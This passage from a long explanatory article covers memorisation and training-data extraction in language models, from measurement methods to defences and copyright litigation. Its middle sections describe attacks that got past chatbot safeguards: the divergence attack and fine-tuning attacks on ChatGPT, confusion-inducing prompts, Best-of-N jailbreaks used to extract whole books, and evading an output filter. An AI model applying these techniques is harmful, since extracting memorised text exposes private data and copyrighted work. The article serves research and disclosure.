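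An exact comparison fails if even one comma differs. When Gemma's developers also accepted near matches, they found about 50% more memorised text. For Gemma 3, accepting near matches increased the amount found about 24-fold, so counting only exact matches would have missed nearly all the text that model could approximately reproduce.

The prefix test shows what someone who already has part of each document could obtain, which is closer to the worst case than extraction without knowing the data. In that kind of extraction, the tester prompts the model with nothing, or with a few random words, collects a large amount of output and searches it for passages that also appear in a big collection of known text. This shows what an outsider with no particular target could obtain. Someone with half a letter may have already seen much of its private content, but the prefix test can still reveal more,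 such as a bank account number when the known half contains only a name and address. The test also suits a developer auditing a model, who already has the training data.

Both methods work best on base models, because alignment training may have taught a chatbot not to recite.

### What raises the rate

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) applied the prefix test to GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. The models were trained on the Pile, a public 825 GB text collection, so the researchers could count how often each passage occurred in the training data. Their main sample deliberately included a lot of heavily repeated text, which shows the trends clearly but makes the memorisation rates much higher than for typical text.

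Larger models memorised more. A tenfold increase in size raised the share of passages extracted by 19 percentage points. Larger models are also better at guessing, so the team ran the same test on GPT-2, which was trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, against 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, and its successes were mostly number sequences and common phrases. Guessing therefore explains only a small part of the result.

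Repetition had a similar effect. The models rarely reproduced passages that occurred only a few times in the training data, and the rate of reproduction rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) measured how often models generate a training passage without being given its prefix, and found that a passage with twice as many copies appears more than twice as often.

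A longer prompt recovers more of the text a model has already memorised. The 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% of the sample after a 50-token prefix and 65% after a 450-token prefix. A failed test with a short prefix is therefore poor evidence that the model has not memorised a text. Developers can partly defend against this kind of recovery by limiting the length of prompts.

On a random sample of the Pile, where most text is not heavily repeated, the largest GPT-Neo model reproduced the last 50 tokens of 7% of 1,000-token passages, compared with 2% for GPT-2. Carlini and colleagues conservatively estimated that at least 1% of the Pile could be extracted from the GPT-Neo model but not from GPT-2.

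Later work confirms the trends, with some qualifications. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) tested Pythia, another open model family trained on the Pile, on 10,000 Enron emails. The greedy prefix test extracted 0.76% of the emails from the model with 1 billion parameters, 1.3% from the one with 2.8 billion and 3.07% from the one with 12 billion. In the Gemma 3 family, the smallest model memorised less than the models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, which differed little from one another.

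Model size is a poor guide to how much models from different families memorise. Meta's 66-billion-parameter OPT model memorised a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo. This could be because OPT's training data only partly overlapped with the Pile, or because its developers had removed duplicates. The total amount of training text also matters. *Hubble* (2025) varied it in a controlled experiment with eight models, which had 1 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens, with or without planted passages in the text. The experiment established that models memorise a passage less strongly when the same number of copies appears in a larger training set, an effect called dilution.

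### From yes or no to a probability

Greedy decoding gives a simple yes or no, but most chatbots choose tokens partly at random. Hayes and colleagues therefore calculate the probability $p_z$ that a model produces the exact suffix in one attempt. For a passage with a prefix of $a$ tokens and a suffix of $k$ tokens, it is the product of the probabilities of the suffix tokens:

$$p_z = \prod_{t=a+1}^{a+k} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

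If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.9, then $p_z = 0.9^{50} \approx 0.5\%$. The number of attempts $n$ needed to extract the passage at least once with probability $p$ follows from the formula for repeated attacks:

$$n \ge \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-p_z)}$$

For an even chance, $n = \log 0.5 / \log(1 - 0.00515) \approx 135$. Small changes in the probability per token have a huge effect:

| Probability of each token | Probability of the 50-token suffix | Attempts for an even chance |
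|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 61% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 7.7% | 9 |
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 135 |
| 0.87 | 0.1% | About 700 |
| 0.80 | 0.0014% | About 49,000 |
| 0.50 | Less than one in a quadrillion | Hundreds of trillions |

A tester with access to the model's probabilities can calculate the chance that it will generate a known passage without making repeated attempts. The tester runs the model over the passage once and multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens. A tester who sees only the generated text has to estimate that chance by sampling. Hayes and colleagues checked the calculation by generating 1,000 continuations for each of 250 passages, and the results agreed.

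The greedy test can understate or overstate how easily random sampling extracts a passage. In one of Hayes and colleagues' examples, the model's most probable token was correct for the first 36 tokens of the suffix, but the correct 37th token ranked second. Greedy decoding chose the wrong token and never returned to the correct text, so the passage counted as not extracted, although random sampling would produce it 16% of the time. In the 0.9 case above, greedy decoding succeeds every time, but a user of a chatbot that samples at random would need over a hundred attempts for an even chance of extracting the passage.

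For the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, the greedy test extracted 1.3% of the emails, while unlimited sampling would extract up to 9%. With fewer than about 17 attempts per email, however, the share of emails with at least a 50% chance of being extracted stayed below the greedy rate. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, but GPT-Neo leaked more at any given number of attempts, so developers who publish only a greedy rate may mislead readers about which model is riskier.

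Calculating the probability of a near match is harder, because a 50-token passage has an enormous number of slight variants. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) uses beam search instead of listing them all. Beam search keeps several of the most probable partial continuations at each step, and if the model has memorised the passage, many of the finished continuations will be near copies. Adding up the probabilities of these near copies gives a lower bound on the true risk, with much less computation than sampling.

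### What testers have recovered from open models

Nasr and colleagues measured how much training text they could extract from nine open models without targeting particular passages. They prompted each model with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia until it had produced a billion tokens, then searched the output for 50-token passages that also appeared in a 9-terabyte collection of web text and other public training data.

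| Model | Parameters (billions) | Share of output that was memorised | Distinct memorised passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama | 7 | 1.438% | 2,899,995 |
| LLaMA | 65 | 0.789% | 2,934,762 |
| Pythia | 6.9 | 0.548% | 1,281,172 |
| Mistral | 7 | 0.515% | 1,322,674 |
| Pythia | 1.4 | 0.453% | 811,384 |
| GPT-Neo | 6 | 0.220% | 591,475 |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 | 0.135% | 165,628 |
| Falcon | 40 | 0.122% | 199,520 |
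| OPT | 6.7 | 0.094% | 108,787 |

An earlier team had confirmed only about 600 memorised passages in GPT-2 by searching the web by hand, so much of the increase comes from automating the search. RedPajama produced nearly twice as much memorised text as LLaMA but slightly fewer distinct passages, because it repeated itself more. The collection includes the training data of RedPajama, Pythia and GPT-Neo, but the team had no complete copy of Mistral's, so they probably missed more of what Mistral had memorised, which makes the ranking less certain.

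Averages like these are a poor guide to how much of any one book a model has memorised. Cooper and colleagues tested 200 books on 14 open models. They moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time, and calculated the probability that each model would produce the last 50 tokens when given the first 50. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%. Most models had memorised almost nothing of most books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, the collection of pirated books in its training data. Yet it had memorised practically all of *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Passages with at least a 50% chance of extraction covered 43% of the *Harry Potter* book, and passages with at least a 1% chance covered 91%.

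The team then tried to extract that whole book. They gave the model the book's first six tokens and let it continue from its own output. The model tended to stop at the ends of chapters, so their program supplied the next chapter heading, but no other text from the book. This produced a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages, with a similarity of 0.992, where 1 means identical. Cooper and colleagues stress that this is an extreme case.

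Popularity helps to explain which books a model memorises, since quotations and copies of famous books are widespread on the web. Training choices also matter. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49% of *The Alchemist*, while DeepSeek and Qwen models of similar size had memorised 4% and 6%.

These results are relevant to *Kadrey*, where Meta's expert could extract no more than 50 tokens from any of the plaintiffs' books. Cooper and colleagues also found little memorisation of most of those books. In *Sandman Slim*, a novel by the lead plaintiff, Richard Kadrey, less than 0.4% of the text was extractable at a probability of 1% or more. But tests with longer prefixes showed that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised most of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, another of the books in the case. Prefix length made an even bigger difference for Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, where the extractable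 share rose from about 12.5% with 50 tokens to nearly 80% with 800.

#### Data from later stages of training

Models also memorise some of the examples that developers use after pretraining to teach them to follow instructions and solve problems. Role tags, which mark who is speaking in a conversation, first appear at this stage. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) therefore gave OLMo 2, an open model with public training data, only the tags that open a user's turn and let it write the rest. It produced questions and answers like those in its post-training data, some nearly identical to real examples.

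The number of such cases found depends on how similarity is measured. In one, the model reproduced a maths problem and its garbled solution but changed the incorrect multiple-choice options. A character-by-character comparison scored it 0.70, well below the usual threshold of 0.9, while a comparison of embeddings scored it 0.99. Barbero and colleagues estimate that string matching misses at least nine-tenths of such cases. The copied errors are convincing evidence of memorisation in this example, but a high embedding score alone is weaker evidence, because two standard exercises can be very similar without either being copied.

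Near copies can be as damaging as exact ones for a developer whose advantage is its carefully prepared examples. Barbero and colleagues trained a fresh base model on about 930,000 extracted examples. It performed nearly as well in most tests as one trained on the originals, though it was clearly worse at following precise instructions. They also found verbatim copies of problems used in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training favours the successful attempts. The copies surprised them because this method doesn't directly train a model to reproduce the question.

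#### Models that fill in gaps

Diffusion language models start from a text with masked tokens and fill them in over several steps, in any order. A tester can therefore give such a model the beginning of a passage, the end, or both. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still calculates the probability of extraction as a product of token probabilities, but it uses each token's probability at the step where the model fills it in.

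In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, Wang and Asokan (2026) varied which 50 tokens of each 100-token passage they revealed to two models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. LLaDA reproduced the rest exactly in 0.18% of cases when all 50 tokens came from the beginning, and in 0.41% when 25 came from each end. Both rates are low, but a test using only prefixes would have missed more than half of the extractable passages.

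The risk was much greater when an attacker had a redacted document and asked the model to fill in the blanks. After training on Enron emails, LLaDA, a diffusion model, recovered 40.5% of the hidden email addresses exactly, compared with 16.3% when it saw only the text before each address. Before that training it recovered 1.4%, so guessing explains very little of the result. Llama 2, a left-to-right model, recovered 35.9% from the preceding text alone, and about 50% when the attacker sampled 16 candidates and used the text after the gap to choose between them. Diffusion models therefore do not clearly leak more overall.

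Wang and Asokan could not test the models' original training data because it is not public. Their results are for 10,000 documents used in five passes of additional training for each model, which favours memorisation.

### Removing memorisation at the source

The easiest way to reduce memorisation is deduplication, which removes repeated text before training. Carlini and colleagues compared three models with 1.5 billion parameters, one trained on a large collection of web pages and two on deduplicated versions of it. Removing exact repeats cut the share of passages extracted from 3.6% to 1.2% for those that originally occurred fewer than 35 times, but made no difference for those with more than about 100 copies. The likely reason is that copies of very common text differ in small ways, so a program that has to search hundreds of gigabytes efficiently misses some of them, and enough remain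 for the model to memorise the text. A tester checking a deduplicated model should therefore group passages by their original number of copies and report the extraction rate for each group.

Deduplication also doesn't help when a model memorises a secret from a single copy. Developers can remove text that looks like card numbers or addresses, as Google did for Gemma, but filters miss data that is in an unfamiliar format or contains typing errors. Google still found potentially personal data among the text Gemma had memorised.

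Differentially private training targets memorisation of text that appears only once in the training data. At each step, it limits how far any one example can move the weights and adds random noise to mask the example's remaining influence. *The Secret Sharer* reports an early test with a number planted in the training data. Ordinary training gave an exposure of 31 bits and a loss of 1.17 on new text. With strong privacy ($\varepsilon = 0.65$), exposure fell to 1.1 bits, indicating practically no memorisation, but the loss rose to 1.69. Private training was also 10 to 100 times slower.

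A tiny amount of noise worked surprisingly well in the same experiment. With $\varepsilon$ at one billion, which is too large to guarantee any meaningful privacy, exposure was 2.8 bits and the loss was only 1.26. A developer might reasonably settle for this, but the only evidence of safety would be that one attack failed on one kind of canary, whereas a small $\varepsilon$ also limits attacks that nobody has tried.

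The guarantee weakens when the same text occurs in several records. One copy can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, but $k$ copies can change it by a factor of up to $e^{k\varepsilon}$. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the limit is about 2.7 for one copy and about 22,000 for ten. Private training therefore works best on deduplicated data.

Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) used private training from the start of pretraining, and at its release was the largest open model trained this way. Tests found no exact or approximate memorisation in it, but did find some in the ordinary Gemma models. Google acknowledges that VaultGemma is less capable than models trained without privacy.

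Unlearning means trying to remove a text from a model after training. The reliable method is to retrain the model without the text, which for a large model can take as much computation as the original training. Methods that need less computation adjust the trained weights, for example by training the model to assign the text a lower probability while also training it on other material to preserve its abilities. The main risk is that the model stops reproducing the text but retains enough of it for someone to recover it. The adjustment can also make the model less accurate on related subjects.

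An unlearned model should behave like one that never trained on the text. For a canary, exposure should return to about 1 bit. An exposure near 0 would mean that the model now ranks the string among the least probable, which makes it stand out almost as clearly as ranking it first. For ordinary text, the tester should compare $p_z$ with its value in a similar model trained without the text, and try longer prefixes and near matches. Training the model briefly on unrelated material and testing again can show whether the text comes back.

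Training a model further on other data does not reliably erase text it has memorised. After LLaDA had been trained on the Enron emails, Wang and Asokan trained it further on general instructions and repeated four of their attacks. All four attacks then recovered fewer email addresses, but three of them recovered as many phone numbers as before, or slightly more.

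## Extracting training data from models trained to refuse

Alignment is also further training, and can leave memorised text in the weights. But a chatbot given the first half of a letter tends to comment on it or offer to edit it instead of continuing it. It may also refuse if its developer has trained it to decline requests for copyrighted or private text. In either case, the prefix test won't detect the letter even if it is in the weights. A tester must therefore get past a guardrail to find out what such a model has memorised.

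### How much alignment conceals

Nasr and colleagues measured the effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the models behind ChatGPT in 2023. They prompted it with the same kind of random Wikipedia snippets they had given the nine open models and collected 50 million tokens of output. Of these tokens, 0.02% belonged to a 50-token passage that also appeared in their collection of web text. The lowest rate among the open models was 0.094%.

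GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions but not to hold conversations, produced 0.85%, about 40 times as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo. This suggests that GPT-3.5 Turbo's lower figure is not just a result of memorising less. But the team presumed that the two were of similar size and could not check, so the models may differ in more than their chat training.

Llama 2 allows a cleaner comparison because Meta released both the base model and the chat model built from it. Across 1,000 prompts, 4.11% of the tokens in the base model's output were memorised, and nearly one reply in ten contained a memorised passage. The chat model produced no memorised passages, so by the 3/N rule its true rate is unlikely to be above about 0.3% of replies.

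So chat training suppresses recitation, but we can't tell from these numbers whether it erased the memorized text or only hid it. Researchers had to extract the text to show that it was still there.

### Two attacks on ChatGPT

Nasr and colleagues used two methods to extract training data from models trained to refuse. In one, the divergence attack, they gave the model a simple repetitive task with no natural end. The model performed the task several hundred times, then began to write unrelated text. Most of this text was nonsense, but a small part was training data. With $200 of queries, the team recovered 27,171 distinct passages word for word. Under this attack, GPT-3.5 Turbo emitted training text about 150 times as often as it had with ordinary prompts, and three times as often as its non-chat version.

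The longest passage, a website's terms of service, was more than 4,000 characters long. Automated tools also found what looked like phone numbers or email addresses in 1,455 of 15,309 replies, or 9.5%.

A plausible explanation is that a context filled with hundreds of repetitions is so unlike the conversations used in chat training that the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining. This can't fully explain the results, because all 12 open models the team tested abandoned the task at least some of the time but almost never went on to recite training text. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro abandoned it in 44% of 3,750 runs, yet the team found text from only 23 training documents, at a cost of $113. The attack did not work on GPT-4. Even on GPT-3.5 Turbo, some versions of the task extracted over 164 times as much training text as others.

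The second attack used fine-tuning, a service that lets customers train a model further on their own examples. Nasr and colleagues submitted 1,000 texts, using the first few words of each as the prompt. Training on these examples makes the model complete a text, as a base model does, instead of answering it. The training cost $3 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and $30 for GPT-4. The team then prompted the models with random snippets again and counted only memorised text that was not in the fine-tuning examples.

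| Share of output tokens that was memorised | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Llama 2 Chat 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model, unchanged | 0.08% | 0.60% | 0.0% |
| After fine-tuning on ordinary documents | 4.27% | 4.8% | 0.12% |
| After fine-tuning on text recovered by the divergence attack | 16.87% | 11.35% | 1.44% |
| Relative without chat training | 2.48% | No comparison | 4.11% |

The figures of 0.08% and 2.48% differ from the earlier 0.02% and 0.85% because they come from a separate, much smaller run of 1,000 prompts. Only about three of the unchanged GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies contained memorised text, so the team's figure of a 210-fold increase is rough. The increase itself is clear, because almost a quarter of the replies contained memorised text after the second kind of fine-tuning.

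Fine-tuning the model on passages it had already recited worked far better than fine-tuning it on ordinary documents. Such examples probably teach it to prefer memorised text, as well as to continue a prompt. If so, the 16.87% figure measures how readily an attacker can extract memorised text, and is a poor guide to how often the model would have recited it before chat training.

Fine-tuning Llama 2 Chat recovered only part of the training data that the base model emits. The chat training may have erased the rest, or this attack may have been too weak to find it. A tester without a base model to compare with wouldn't know that anything was missing.

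An attacker can also use a fine-tuned model to try to extract a particular document. When given the opening of a text that GPT-3.5 Turbo was known to have memorised, the tuned model produced the next 50 tokens exactly in more than 75% of cases. It did so in 4% of cases for excerpts from published books, which may not have been in the training data. A tuned GPT-4 reconstructed parts of several *New York Times* articles.

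Nasr and colleagues discovered the divergence attack on July 11, 2023, reported it to OpenAI on August 30 and waited 90 days before publishing. By the time of the 2025 paper, that attack had been patched. They warn that the general problem of divergence remains, and that the fine-tuning attack seems harder to fix without significant changes to fine-tuning services.

### Confusing a model on purpose

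Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025), in *Retracing the Past*, investigated why divergence sometimes leads to training text and usually does not. They gave the base model Llama 2 70B 500 repetitive tasks and recorded how uncertain it was about each next token. The usual measure of this uncertainty is entropy. If $p_{t,u}$ is the probability of token $u$ at position $t$, the entropy in bits is

$$H_t = -\sum_{u} p_{t,u} \log_2 p_{t,u}$$

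The entropy is 0 bits when the model is certain of the next token, 1 bit when two tokens are equally likely, and about 10 bits when a thousand are.

The model abandoned the task in 78% of runs. When it went on to recite text, a sustained period of high entropy came first. Entropy sometimes rose in the other runs too, but typically by less and for less time. Ko and colleagues report that recitation did not seem to happen without uncertainty, but they do not claim that uncertainty is enough to cause it.

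Their confusion-inducing attack drops the repetitive task and searches directly for a string of tokens that keeps the entropy high. The search uses gradients, so it requires the model's weights, and the team tested only open models. It worked well on base models. Of 500 outputs from Llama 2 70B, 22.2% contained an exact 50-token match with public training data, compared with 10.8% for strings of random tokens.

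Aligned models gave up much less. On Llama 2 Chat, the attack alone succeeded in 1.2% of outputs, the same as random tokens. The team therefore fine-tuned the aligned models first, on questions paired with answers to other questions. This raised the rate to 3.0% on Llama 2 Chat, 6.0% on Llama 3 Instruct 70B and 2.8% on the smaller Llama 3.1 Instruct 8B. (The paper's introduction gives 18.8% for the 70B Llama 3 model, but that figure accepts passages in which up to 10 of the 50 tokens are wrong.)

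Random tokens did nearly as well on Llama 2 Chat after the same fine-tuning, succeeding in 12 of 500 outputs (2.4%), compared with 15 for the carefully chosen tokens. That gap could easily be luck, so most of the gain on this model came from the fine-tuning and little, if any, from the choice of tokens. The team also left out the role tags that a commercial chatbot would add, to measure the worst case. The study is better evidence about how recitation begins than about the risk from a chatbot used through an app.

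### Whole books from commercial chatbots

Nasr and colleagues mostly recovered scattered passages. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues asked whether someone could extract a long, continuous text from a commercial model with its guardrails in place. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, they tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 with only black-box access.

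They tried to extract 13 books, most of them chosen because an earlier study had found them heavily memorised in Llama 3.1 70B. All but *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby* were under copyright in the US. As a control, they added *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel published on July 31, 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs.

The first of the procedure's two phases was a probe. The team gave the model part of a book's opening, usually from its first sentence or two, and asked it to continue the text exactly. Gemini and Grok complied. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused, so the team applied Hughes and colleagues' Best-of-N jailbreak to the instruction, with up to 10,000 attempts. The probe succeeded if one unbroken run of matching words covered at least 60% of the expected continuation.

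In the second phase, the program repeatedly asked the model to continue until the model refused or marked the end of the book, or until the program reached a limit on requests. The team supplied no more of the book's text, so anything that matched later chapters had to come from the model.

They scored the output by near-verbatim recall, the share of the book's words that came back in the right order within long, almost exact passages. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the best runs gave these results:

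| Model | Jailbreak attempts in the probe | Near-verbatim recall | Requests to continue | Cost of the second phase | Longest passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 480 | $119.97 | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% | 171 | $2.44 | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% | 52 | $8.16 | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 31 | $1.37 | 821 words |

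Even the 4.0% from GPT-4.1 amounts to about 3,200 words. The costs differ mainly because of the companies' prices and the number and length of the replies. Long conversations with Claude cost more, often over $100 per book, while a run on Gemini typically cost less than $1.

*Harry Potter* was an unusually favourable case, since most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. Claude also returned more than 94% of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, and at least 32% of three other books. *The Duchess War*, a romance novel by Courtney Milan, failed the probe on all four models. The control also failed on all four, as expected if the models were reciting text rather than guessing it.

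In a typical run, the model followed the book for part of the first chapter and then drifted into its own text. GPT-4.1's continuation of *A Game of Thrones* had the right characters in similar scenes, but none of it matched closely enough to count as extraction. For long books, a small percentage can still be a lot of text. The 1.3% of the same novel that Grok reproduced was about 3,700 words.

#### What a low score means

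GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, and it eventually refused in all the other runs that got past the probe. To see whether the refusals were hiding more of the text, the team started again from the first sentence of each chapter and repeated any request the model refused. The model sometimes granted a request it had refused a little earlier, so the 4.0% result partly reflected its refusals. The second method recovered more text, but it also gave the model more of the book, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

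Ahmed and colleagues say that their results do not rank the models. They tuned the settings separately for each one, mostly reported the run that recovered the most text, and used a jailbreak on only two of the four. The results therefore don't show that Claude, at 95.8%, had memorised more than Grok had, or that GPT-4.1, with its low score, resists extraction in general. Changing two settings that discourage repetition greatly affected how much of the same book they recovered from Gemini. A fair ranking would need many more books and runs under matched conditions.

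The team informed Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI on September 9, 2025, and all but xAI acknowledged the report. By November 29, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat app. When the 90-day waiting period ended on December 9, the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

Newer models have replaced all four, and nobody seems to have published a comparable test of the models released in 2026. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuning made production models reproduce large parts of books, but it also tested older models, and its main measure is disputed. The extraction rates of current chatbots are therefore unknown. They could be lower, since developers have had more than a year to respond, or higher, since larger models tend to memorise more.

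### How the defences held up

Refusal training delayed the extraction of books more than it prevented it. Gemini and Grok did not refuse the probe. Claude refused at first, but in the final experiments, once a jailbreak had worked, it answered hundreds of requests to continue without refusing again. Its training seems to have been much better at stopping it from starting a recitation than from continuing one. GPT-4.1 was harder to jailbreak, often requiring 10 to 1,000 times as many attempts, but its later refusals did more to limit the leak because they reduced the number of pages an attacker could extract with each successful jailbreak.

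Output filters work whether or not the model refuses. A simple filter against recitation compares each reply with an index of protected text and blocks the reply if too many consecutive words match. The developer has to decide which texts to index and how long a match to allow. A five-word limit will block common phrases and legitimate quotations, while a 200-word limit will let whole paragraphs through. Changing a few words can also make the filter miss a passage that a reader would still recognise.

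When Ahmed and colleagues tested Gemini, a filter began returning empty replies after a number of requests, with a link to Google's documentation on the recitation of copyrighted material. Testers can use such replies to identify the source of a block, since an empty reply with an explanatory code comes from the software around the model, while a refusal in words usually comes from the model itself. The team adjusted its requests and settings until the filter mostly stopped interfering, then recovered three-quarters of the book. It also found settings that avoided most refusals and filters on the other models.

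A filter that checks replies one at a time can miss a book extracted in small pieces. A filter that checked the whole conversation would have more text to examine, since even the shortest *Harry Potter* run involved asking the model to continue 31 times. Counting these requests would not be enough, because someone drafting a novel with a chatbot also sends many. The filter would have to join the replies and compare the result with known books.

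Defences can also make a model less useful. In *CopyShield*, Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) compared three defences on a small Llama model they had trained to memorise five public-domain novels. Given 150 tokens from one of the books, the unprotected model reproduced an average of 26% of the next 200 tokens.

| Defence | Share of text reproduced | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the scores of tokens favoured by a second model trained on the same books | 19–20% | Almost none |
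| Train the model to prefer refusing over copying | 0.2% | 58% of answers to factual questions fell into repetitive loops |
| Refuse if a classifier detects recitation in the model's activations | 2.9% | The model also refused 84% of requests to describe events in the books |

Training the model to refuse looks like the best of these methods on leakage alone, but it ruined most of the answers to legitimate questions. The damage depends on the model, since the loops affected only 10–14% of answers on a Mistral model. Alshehyari and colleagues measured leakage with plain prefixes, the easiest kind of test to pass. Given what happened with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a score of 0.2% on that test does not show that the text is gone.

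Fine-tuning is the hardest route to close. Screening customers' examples for harmful content would not have stopped Nasr and colleagues, who raised the rate from 0.08% to 4.27% by fine-tuning on ordinary documents paired with their own first words. A developer could instead test each tuned model for recitation before the customer gets access, or keep an output filter running on it. Withdrawing the service would also work, but every customer with an honest use for it would lose access. None of these options exists for an open model, because anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune them privately.

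A leak from a fine-tuned model can show that the original model had memorised a text, but an ordinary user of the chatbot might never be able to obtain that text. Cooper, a co-author of both the ChatGPT and the book studies, points out in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) that fine-tuning produces a different model from the one the public uses.

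### Does expensive extraction matter?

Extracting *Harry Potter* from Claude cost about $120, more than a new copy of the book, and Ahmed and colleagues repeat an earlier remark that there are easier ways to pirate a book. Cooper argues that every extraction study of a commercial system should report its cost, which helps determine whether an attack is practical. Cooper also distinguishes between whether a model has memorised a text and whether its output could replace the original in the market. A scattered or expensive copy may be strong evidence of memorisation but a poor substitute for the book.

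The cost argument is weaker for Gemini, which returned most of the same book for $2.44 without a jailbreak. The extracted text still had gaps, and the procedure required some programming, but prices for a given level of AI capability have tended to fall.

Evidence about ordinary use comes from the lawsuit by *The New York Times* and other publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft. OpenAI's lawyers argued that "normal people do not use OpenAI's products in this way", according to Futurism's *Researchers Just Found Something That Could Shake the AI Industry*. *Explaining regurgitation* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 cases of verbatim copying, or 0.00012%. The publishers' experts found similar or lower rates, from 0.00011% for the *Times* down to 0.000002% for *The Intercept*. The longest passages had 29 and 43 words, close to the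 50-token minimum that researchers use.

Deliberate attacks extracted more. The publishers' experts sent over 250 million prompts to non-public models and to configurations available only through the API. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that they extracted partial copies of fewer than 2.6% of the works in the case, and on average less than 4.4% of each. It also reports that the publishers are suing over 10.8 million works. If the 2.6% refers to all of them, the experts could have extracted parts of as many as 280,000.

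The low rate in ordinary conversations is good evidence that few users receive copied articles. It reveals little about how much the model has memorised, because most users weren't asking for articles. Even at that rate, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200 verbatim copies.

The sample is contested. The publishers accuse OpenAI of deleting conversation logs and hiding for two years that it had tools to search ChatGPT's output for their text, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. They asked for sanctions that could bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations. OpenAI denies breaking a preservation order or misrepresenting its ability to search, as Moreno (2026) reports in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*. It nevertheless cited the 24 cases again in an October 23 brief, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes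 the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). In early November the parties were still waiting for a ruling on whether the case could be decided without a trial.

The difficulty of extraction may also affect whether a court treats the model itself as a copy. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, predict that American courts will find a copy of a work in a model only if the work is straightforward to extract, though they consider this result unsatisfying as policy. (Lemley has represented AI companies in copyright cases, including Meta in *Kadrey*.) Under the test they predict, Gemini's immediate compliance would be stronger evidence of a copy than a recitation obtained from GPT-4.1 after 5,179 attempts. The Munich court took the opposite view of copies in the weights.

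The cost of extraction protects private text less well than published books. Someone who wants a stranger's medical letter can't buy it in a bookshop, as they could *Harry Potter*, and may be willing to pay $120 to extract it. Nasr and colleagues confirmed extracted passages by matching them to text on the public web, so every passage they confirmed was already public. Developers also train models on licensed and proprietary data, and Nasr and colleagues note the growing use of medical, financial and legal records. An outsider who extracted such a record, or a tester trying to confirm the leak, would have no public copy to check it against.

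## Telling a real leak from a coincidence

A model's reply can match a real document the model never memorised. The model may have guessed the words, invented a detail that happens to be true, or copied the text from the prompt. A tester has to rule out these explanations before reporting a leak.

### How a test reports a leak that isn't there

Invented personal data is easy to mistake for a leak. A model trained on millions of phone numbers can produce a new one with a real area code and the right number of digits. If half the possible numbers in that area code are in use, about half of the invented ones will belong to somebody, so a tester who calls one and reaches a person has almost no evidence of a leak. Email addresses are even weaker evidence, because many employers build them from first and last names, and a model that has learned the pattern can produce a correct address that wasn't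 in its training data.

A link the model could not have inferred, such as the right phone number for a particular person, is better evidence. A tester can ask for the numbers of 200 people and check the last four digits of each answer. A random guess at those digits is right about once in 10,000 tries, so three correct answers would be very hard to explain as luck.

Formulaic text, such as legal notices, software licences and lists of consecutive numbers, also causes false leaks because any competent model can continue it. This largely explains how GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages from a collection it was not trained on.

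A model can also copy the text from the prompt. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, asked a chat version of the open model OLMo 2 to repeat 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 that were not in it. It repeated both kinds at the same rate, because it only had to follow the instruction.

In one published method, a program searches for a prompt that makes the model produce a chosen sentence, and the sentence counts as memorised if the prompt is shorter than the sentence. Cooper and colleagues used this method to get a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky from Llama 2 13B. It worked equally well on a remark of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in the 2026 NBA Finals, long after Llama 2 was trained. Success with this method is therefore not enough to show that the model memorised Gretzky's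 line.

### Why the usual minimum is 50 tokens

Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, because the chance of guessing a passage falls quickly with its length. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of guessing each token of a text it has never seen. It will get ten tokens in a row right 11% of the time, but 50 in a row only about once in 70,000 attempts.

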